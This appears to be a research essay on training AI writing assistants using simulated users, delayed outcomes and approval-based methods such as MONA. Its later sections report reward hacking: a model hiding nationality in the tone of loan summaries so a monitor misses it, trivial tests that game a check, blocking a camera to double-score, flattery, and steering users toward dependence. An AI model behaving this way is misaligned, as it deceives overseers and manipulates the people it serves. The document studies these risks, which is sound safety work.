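The writers rated their own documents as soon as they finished, so the study measured immediate approval. People seem to like an assistant that plans two turns ahead, but no readers judged the blog posts, so we don't know whether the posts were any better for them.

To see how the method would treat the grant proposal, suppose the charity's goal document reports a 12% gain in two schools. These scores are invented:

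| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in three continuations | 0.30, 0.30, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.36 |
| Average similarity | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Interactivity | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Length penalty | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Total reward | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The simulated user usually supplies the missing 12% after Edit B, but thinks to add it in only one of three continuations after Edit A. Edit B therefore scores higher, though nearly all of its lead comes from interactivity and only 0.06 from the document. The calculation doesn't include a reviewer's judgment. If the charity's example of a good proposal were an old one full of "clear gains", the similarity score would favour Edit A.

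### Predicting the writer's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, train an assistant to predict the user's reply to each draft before showing it. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. If the predicted reply to a new draft sounds dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, and the user sees only the last version.

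During training, a larger model simulates the user and replies to every draft, including the ones the assistant discarded. The assistant learns to predict these replies. It also receives one reward for the whole conversation, based on how closely the final document matches a reference article, with a small penalty subtracted for the user's effort.

The writing task came from Wu and colleagues' collection. Zeng and colleagues measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on words that appear in the same order in both texts. The untrained model scored 13.7 out of 100, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 17.9, and the one trained by the new method scored 19.1. The 1.2-point difference between the two trained models is only about two standard errors, and each method was run only once. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also stopped after its first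 draft, so it never used any feedback.

A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same procedure but had no training in prediction. It scored 18.0 against the full method's 19.1, a difference that could be chance. The difference in effort was much clearer, since this version needed 4.7 user replies per conversation and the full method needed 3.9. So for writing, the evidence that prediction saves the user effort is stronger than the evidence that it improves the document.

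The simulation predicts the writer's immediate approval. If the simulated writer replies "Great, thanks" to Edit A, the assistant shows Edit A. If the simulated writer replies "Could you add the figure?" to Edit B, the assistant revises Edit B before the real writer sees it, because a fixed list of rules treats question marks and the phrases "could you" and "add" as signs of dissatisfaction. Ideally, the assistant would ask for the figure instead. It can learn to prefer asking only from the final reward, and only if the reference article contains the figure.

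Rewarding questions for their own sake didn't help. When Zeng and colleagues pushed the assistant to keep its options open, questions rose from 33% to 46% of its actions in the writing task, but the score fell from 19.1 to 18.8. In mathematics, the score fell by seven points. They have not yet tested the method with human users, and they call doing so the most important next step.

### Preferences carried across sessions

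Delayed effects may also appear in the writer's next document. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users who each worked with an assistant in 20 sessions. Each user had three fixed preferences, such as wanting the main points at the end of a reply. After a session, the assistant wrote notes on what it had learned about the user, which it could read in later sessions.

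With Llama 3.3 70B, the notes reduced the number of times a user had to repeat a preference from 2.98 to 1.96 per session, and the share of problems solved rose from 41.8% to 46.4%. Repetitions fell fastest over the first five sessions. A smaller model, however, solved slightly fewer problems with notes than without them until the researchers trained it to write better ones, rewarding it for recording every preference the user had insisted on and inventing none.

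The simulated tasks were mathematics, logic and exam questions, including medical ones, but a human study with 19 people included writing. In the group that switched between writing, mathematics and programming, a typical third session took 4 turns with notes and 8 without. The participants adopted preferences for the study, and some found the notes less useful when the type of task changed.

The simulated users were also stricter than real people. If a reply contained the right information in the wrong style, they used none of it. Mehri and colleagues designed them this way to measure how well the assistant followed preferences, and they acknowledge that real users can often benefit from such a reply. Part of the rise in solved problems therefore came from this rule.

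Remembering preferences is also different from learning from outcomes. If a charity says in every session that it likes confident prose, the assistant will offer something like Edit A without being asked, and the charity will have less to correct. The notes would be more useful if they recorded that a funder rejected the last proposal because it didn't give the size of the pilot. The method allows this, but somebody would have to tell the assistant about the rejection.

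### How simulated users differ from real ones

All of these methods depend on simulated people, which two tests from 2026 compared with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same assistant that 31 simulated users worked with. The best simulation scored 76 out of 100 on an index of how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of people, while groups of people compared with one another scored about 93.

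The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start, were rarely confused, and quietly changed course when the assistant made a mistake, whereas a person would object. They also gave higher ratings than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so better models may not solve the problem.

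This matters for Edit B, because a cooperative simulated writer fills in the missing figure almost every time. Real writers may delete the placeholder, forget about it or not know the answer. If the writer supplies the figure in only one of three continuations and the other two score 0.30, Edit B's average similarity in the invented table falls to about 0.34, the same as Edit A's. An assistant trained with cooperative simulated writers would probably ask for more information than real writers are willing to give.

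Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the realism of simulated users affects training. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model told to act like a user, the usual method and the one Wu and colleagues used. Another was a model trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

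In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic model won 58% of the time. Other AI models then judged the two trained assistants on a separate set of real requests. The gap was among the largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the more realistic model met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria, and in editing, where it met 10.2 points more. There was no clear difference in mathematics and programming, probably because answers there are right or wrong regardless of the user.

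Making the role-playing model larger didn't help the assistant, but making the realistic model larger did. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages and varied personalities helped somewhat.

The two tests don't agree entirely. Suh and colleagues built their realistic simulation using the method behind an earlier one, UserLM-8B, but UserLM-8B scored only 62 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the role-playing models. Its small size may partly explain the low score. Customer service also requires a simulated user to stick to a detailed script, which a model trained on casual chat may do badly. A simulation could also be a poor likeness of the average person and still expose an assistant to the right sort of awkward behaviour.

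Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customers against people. In all ten shopping scenarios, the model chose the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people. But a majority vote leaves out the people who disagreed, and it is easier to predict how people feel about a television with the wrong resolution than about a paragraph. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour instead of the average. That seems the better test for writing, since a charity's treasurer and its founder may react quite differently to the same edit.

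In their human study, Suh and colleagues also asked people which assistant they preferred. So even the best evidence for realistic simulations shows only that they increase approval. Nobody has yet shown that they lead to documents that work better on readers.

### Dividing credit among many edits

Suppose a charity accepts 20 edits and wins its grant. Nineteen of the edits helped, and one, Edit A, did some harm. If the assistant gets one reward for the whole proposal, training makes all 20 kinds of edit more likely. Zeng and colleagues' method works this way. It compares four conversations about the same task and gives equal credit to every question and draft in the best one, including any that wasted time.

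Over many proposals, the mistakes partly cancel because Edit A will also appear in proposals that fail, but not if the same edits tend to appear together. An assistant that writes sentences like Edit A may also be good at correcting grammar, and we can't tell from the overall reward that only the grammar corrections helped.

Wu and colleagues' method handles this better. It starts from the same point in the conversation, tries different replies and simulates what follows each. Since everything before that point is identical, any real difference in the average outcome comes from the reply:

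credit for an edit = average outcome with the edit − average outcome with the alternative

Simulating outcomes requires many continuations. A proposal with 20 edits, two options for each edit and three continuations per option needs 120. Three continuations per option are still too few to judge one edit. If an edit changes the outcome by a fifth of the typical spread between continuations, a reliable comparison takes about 390 continuations of each option, by the same calculation as for the number of writers in a study. A developer can use far fewer in training because errors average out over thousands of examples, but the result for any single edit may be wrong.

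Some apparent differences will also be due to chance. In Wu and colleagues' training data for documents, the replies the method chose had an average reward of 0.312, compared with 0.246 for those it rejected. Because the method used these same noisy scores to choose the replies, the true difference is probably smaller.

Another option is to have the simulated user rate the assistant after every turn. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to do this from their own point of view. These ratings make it easy to divide credit among the turns, but a rating given straight after a turn still measures immediate approval, even though it comes from a simulated person. A developer could use the final outcome to set the total credit and the ratings to divide it among the turns.

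No method can give each edit a fixed value if the edits depend on one another. For example, the credit for using the abbreviation "RP" in a later section would depend on which opening the simulation started from.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the problems of simulated people, but they are scarce. Suppose 10% of proposals written with the current assistant win funding, and a new version would raise this to 12%. To detect the difference reliably, a company needs the results of about 3,800 proposals for each version. If only 30% of charities report their results, about 12,800 proposals must be written with each version to get that many. Charities that won are probably more likely to report, which would make both versions look better than they are and could bias the comparison towards either one.

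Other kinds of writing get results sooner. An email often gets an answer within a day, so a company could train on whether the recipient replied. But a confusing email may get more replies than a clear one, because people write back to ask what it meant. The company would need to know whether the sender got what they wanted, which would require reading the reply or asking the sender.

When there are too few real outcomes for training, there may still be enough to test a simulation. A developer could collect 200 pairs of old proposals, each with one that a funder accepted and one that the same funder rejected, and measure how often the simulated reviewer picks the accepted one. If it is right only about half the time, its scores are unsuitable for training. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 65% would be clearly better than chance. If funders accept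 10% of proposals, the developer would need to collect about 2,000 to find 200 that were accepted.

A simulated reviewer could pass this test and still miss the effect of a single sentence, since funded and rejected proposals usually differ in many ways. To check for this, the developer could make two versions of a proposal that differ only in the choice between Edit A and Edit B, and compare the simulated reviewer's scores with those of real reviewers. The developer would also have to repeat the test after training, because the assistant will have learned to write whatever the simulated reviewer scores highly, and its scores may no longer predict real decisions.

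## Whether an assistant should be trained on long-term outcomes

Even if a simulated reviewer could predict every grant decision correctly, training an assistant on long-term outcomes might not be a good idea, because a charity cares about more than winning the grant. Suppose the funder likes confident claims and prefers Edit A, which promises "clear gains in reading", to Edit B, which admits that the pilot covered only two schools. An assistant trained on funding decisions would learn to write edits like A. A director who considers A misleading would rather send B and accept a lower chance of funding.

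### The case for the writer's choice

One way to protect the director is to treat the writer's choice as final. Whoever decides which long-term outcome to measure may have a different idea of a good document than the writer does. A man writing a eulogy for his brother may keep a rambling story about a fishing trip that an editor would cut, because half the people at the funeral were on the trip. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits predicted ordinary users' choices no better than chance, so an assistant trained to score well on it would probably change many things its users like.

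In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason to defer to the user. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own can disempower that user, however good its developers' intentions. They don't object to all dependence on technology. By their standard, people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost nothing that matters. The same probably goes for a writer who forgets the rules for semicolons, but not for one who can no longer tell whether a letter says what she thinks.

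This is a good argument for letting people reject any edit, but a weaker one for training on the edits they accept. Training pools everyone's choices, so if 70% of writers choose Edit A and 30% choose Edit B, the assistant can learn to almost never write B. Writers who prefer B can still reject A, but their preference has little effect on what the assistant offers. A company can leave the final decision to the writer and still use other evidence to decide which edits to suggest.

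The argument is also stronger for considered trade-offs than for mistakes, and the two look the same in a log of accepted edits. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who wants to protect a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to draft a public comment. Saving time is a good reason to use the draft. But if the draft misstates the person's position, they have acted against their own values by using it, even though their values haven't changed and they could have written the comment themselves.

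### What users liked and what they regretted

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated how likely the rest were to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or what happened next.

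Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, and many of these involved writing. When users handed over decisions that depended on their values, the AI most often wrote a complete script for them, such as a ready-to-send message to a partner.

In one group of about 50 cases, users said they regretted sending romantic interests, former partners and relatives texts that the AI had drafted or coached them on. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

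The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values, but above average when users had come to believe something false, probably because most of them still believed it.

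These results suggest that people like a ready-made message until they see the consequences. But the ratings came from different conversations, so they don't show anyone changing their mind. The classifier also used expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so we would expect those conversations to get low ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. However, regret is probably more common than the researchers could detect, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the assistant.

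The researchers also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They invented 360 conversations designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Having more replies to pick from barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. So although users' ratings seemed to favour disempowering replies, the reward model neither favoured them nor selected against them.

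Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes for users and having assistants check in with them from time to time. For a message to a former partner, the outcome might be whether the sender still stands by it a week later.

### How distant rewards can lead to steering

Some AI safety researchers worry that an assistant trained on distant outcomes could improve those outcomes by changing what the user does or wants.

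Suppose the charity wants to bring its reading lessons to small rural schools, but the funder prefers large city schools, where a grant reaches more children. Over ten sessions, the assistant suggests an example from a city school, asks about partners in the city and shortens the section on rural children. Each step is reasonable, and together they raise the chance of a grant from 10% to 20%, but the charity may end up with money for a project it didn't set out to run. Training that rewards grants makes this pattern more common, even though nobody programmed the assistant to redirect charities.

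A human adviser might recommend the same change, but a good one would point it out and ask whether the charity wanted it. Training on the funding decision alone doesn't reward the assistant for asking.

The danger is more obvious when the later reward depends on the user's future behaviour. Suppose an assistant can either explain its edits or just make them. If it explains them, a writer accepts 12 edits in her current proposal and 6 in the next, because she has learned to do more herself. If it doesn't, she accepts 10 and then 15. An assistant rewarded only for edits accepted in the current proposal would learn to explain (12 against 10), while one rewarded for both proposals would learn not to explain, which keeps her dependent on it (25 against 18).

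*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a similar risk in recommendation systems. A system rewarded for clicks or viewing time can gradually shift people's tastes towards content that holds their attention better but informs them less.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the action they expect their overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length, instead of choosing actions by their expected results. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines the target as how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection", and notes that a formal version would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection". For a writing assistant, the operator could be the writer or someone the company employs.

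An approval-directed chess program plays moves that its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves are more likely to win. Its play is therefore limited by the overseer's understanding as well as its own. But Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage with this approach. If a bored overseer rates every edit as fine, the assistant will be mediocre, but training will not have rewarded it for moving the charity's project to the city.

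How the overseer rates actions also matters. Suppose the assistant assigns a 90% probability to reading scores having risen by 12%, and the writer knows the true figure. If the writer rates the best edit 1 and every other edit 0, the expected rating is 0.9 for writing "12%" and 0.1 for leaving a gap, so the assistant writes the figure. If the writer instead rates a correct figure 1, a gap 0.95 and a false figure 0, the expected rating is still 0.9 for writing the figure but 0.95 for leaving a gap, so the assistant leaves the gap. A log that records only which edit a writer picked resembles the all-or-nothing ratings, because it doesn't show how bad the other edit would have been.

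### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". At each step, the overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, and the training counts only that estimate and the step's immediate reward:

ordinary training maximises: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA maximises: rᵢ + aᵢ

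Here rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i, T is the last step, and aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much step i will help later. Since MONA leaves out the later rewards, training can't reinforce a step for what it actually led to, so the step has to look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the current ones. The current reward includes the overseer's rating, so the system can still gain by making a bad step look good.

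Three tests compared MONA with ordinary training, and the one closest to writing concerned loans. A model summarised each loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

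With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that. It had learned to describe English applicants in more doubtful terms than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and then used the tone of the summary to decide. Another model checked the summaries for mentions of nationality and found almost none. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

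In a programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write the same trivial test ten times, such as sorting a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The programs it wrote under MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate, harder tests.

MONA's success here depended partly on the overseer's taste. In *43*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) points out that the trivial tests were correct, so an overseer who checked only correctness would have had no reason to mark them down. David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, answers that the AI rater probably also had a slight preference for more thorough tests. He expects human raters to be similar, because the early steps of a trick usually look a bit odd even to someone who can't work out the trick.

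The remaining test was a simple game in which the model was meant to push one box into a hole but could score twice by first blocking a camera. In the released results that Heath examined, a model with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval ratings used in the MONA training came from a perfect solution to the game. When Heath replaced them with the predictions of a simple trained model, the model from the best run still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training was also hundreds of times shorter, so the model may have learned too little to cheat.

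### What MONA gives up

MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A writing assistant might similarly suggest opening a grant proposal with a child's misspelled thank-you note. Funders might respond well to it, but a cautious overseer would reject the idea before any funder saw it.

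How much training with MONA reduces performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval ratings correctly measure how well an expert would do from each point onwards, a system trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert. Even so, they advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because developers could detect and fix most of the cheating, though models have become far more capable since then.

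MONA also doesn't solve the problem of Edit A, where the writer sees one confident sentence, likes it and accepts it in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix this kind of problem, and they give flattery in chatbots as an example. Training on separate decisions to accept or reject an edit is already short-sighted in MONA's sense. So the safety argument supports keeping approval as the training target, but only if the approval becomes better informed.

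Showing the overseer what happened next can bring back unwanted behavior. When Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals about nationality returned. They also worry that Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings, which can reduce flattery, may reward a system for arranging outcomes that only look good. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to judge a step, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies four of them to the grant proposal.

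| How the overseer judges an edit | Example | How the assistant could earn undeserved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts its later value | An editor decides whether mentioning the two schools will help | By making this edit look better than it is |
| Relies on a better forecaster | Former grant reviewers predict the score | By writing something the reviewers know will score well for a bad reason |
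| Watches a simulation | A simulated reviewer scores the finished proposal | By exploiting the simulated reviewer's weaknesses |
| Waits for the real result | The funder decides | By steering the charity towards an easier project |

A company can still learn from real decisions without rewarding the assistant for them directly. For example, it could train its overseers on old proposals written without the assistant's help, along with the funders' reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The overseers would then know more about what persuades funders, but they would still judge each new edit before the funder decided on the proposal.

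An overseer's predictions could still be wrong. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2020, and Filan retells his example. An AI writes the first paragraph of a book that is going to be propaganda for AI. The overseer doesn't realise this and expects the finished book to sell well. The overseer therefore approves the paragraph, so even short-sighted training rewards the first step of a bad plan.

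### What the writer would want on reflection

Christiano also says that better-informed approval should aim for the user's "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what the user would want the assistant to do next, given more thought and information. These preferences can differ from what the user says or clicks now.

"Short-term" here describes the action, not the reasons for it. In an online discussion, someone asked Christiano whether such an AI would conclude that people want junk food, since they enjoy the taste. He replied that people's preferences about the near future depend partly on what will happen later. Similarly, a charity may want Edit B today because of a decision the funder will make in three months.

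This idea can conflict with the writer's right to choose. An assistant that predicts what the director would want on reflection might insert Edit B after she has picked Edit A, and she would have no way to check the prediction. Christiano acknowledges that imagined reflection may be a poor guide, because a person who thought long enough might become more selfish or adopt values they now reject. Helping writers reflect and then asking them what they want is safer, and an assistant could do this in at least three ways.

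It could show the edit in the whole document, which would make a twentieth one-line summary much less appealing.

The assistant could state what each edit removes. For example, a note under Edit A might read, "This edit removes the statement that the pilot covered only two schools." If the note reduced the number of writers who choose A from 70 in 100 to 45, a reward model trained on their choices would favour B. The 45 who still want A may have good reasons, and they would still be able to choose it.

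The assistant could ask the writer again the next day. By then the writer may have forgotten how pleasant it was to finish the paragraph, and there may still be time to change the proposal before the deadline.

### The limits of reflection

A writer who accepts 50 edits a day and takes 20 seconds to reconsider each one would spend nearly 17 extra minutes a day, which few people would tolerate for the sake of a better assistant. A company could instead ask about two edits a day, chosen at random, which would take 40 seconds. With 100,000 writers, that would still produce 200,000 considered judgements a day, enough to train a reward model that then scores everyone's edits. But the people who answer would probably be less busy than those who don't, and might have more patience for gaps and caveats.

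People don't necessarily gain the knowledge they lack by thinking longer. The students, for example, gave reasons for accepting flawed suggestions. A director who has never sat on a grant panel may think about Edit A for a long time and still not know how reviewers will react to it.

The way an edit is described can also influence a writer's reflection on it. "Removes: the pilot covered only two schools" and "Removes: a detail about the pilot" are both accurate notes on Edit A, but they would probably lead to different choices. The company, or a model that isn't rewarded for acceptances, should therefore write such notes to a fixed standard. A delay can also bias the writer's answer, because after a day she may have got used to the new sentence and started to think of it as her own.

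The next-day question could bring back the incentive that MONA removes. If training rewards everything the assistant did in a session whenever the writer still likes the edits the next morning, the assistant could learn to end each session by telling writers how much stronger their proposals have become. To avoid this, the company should use the writer's answer to score only the edit it concerns, so that training never rewards the closing compliment.
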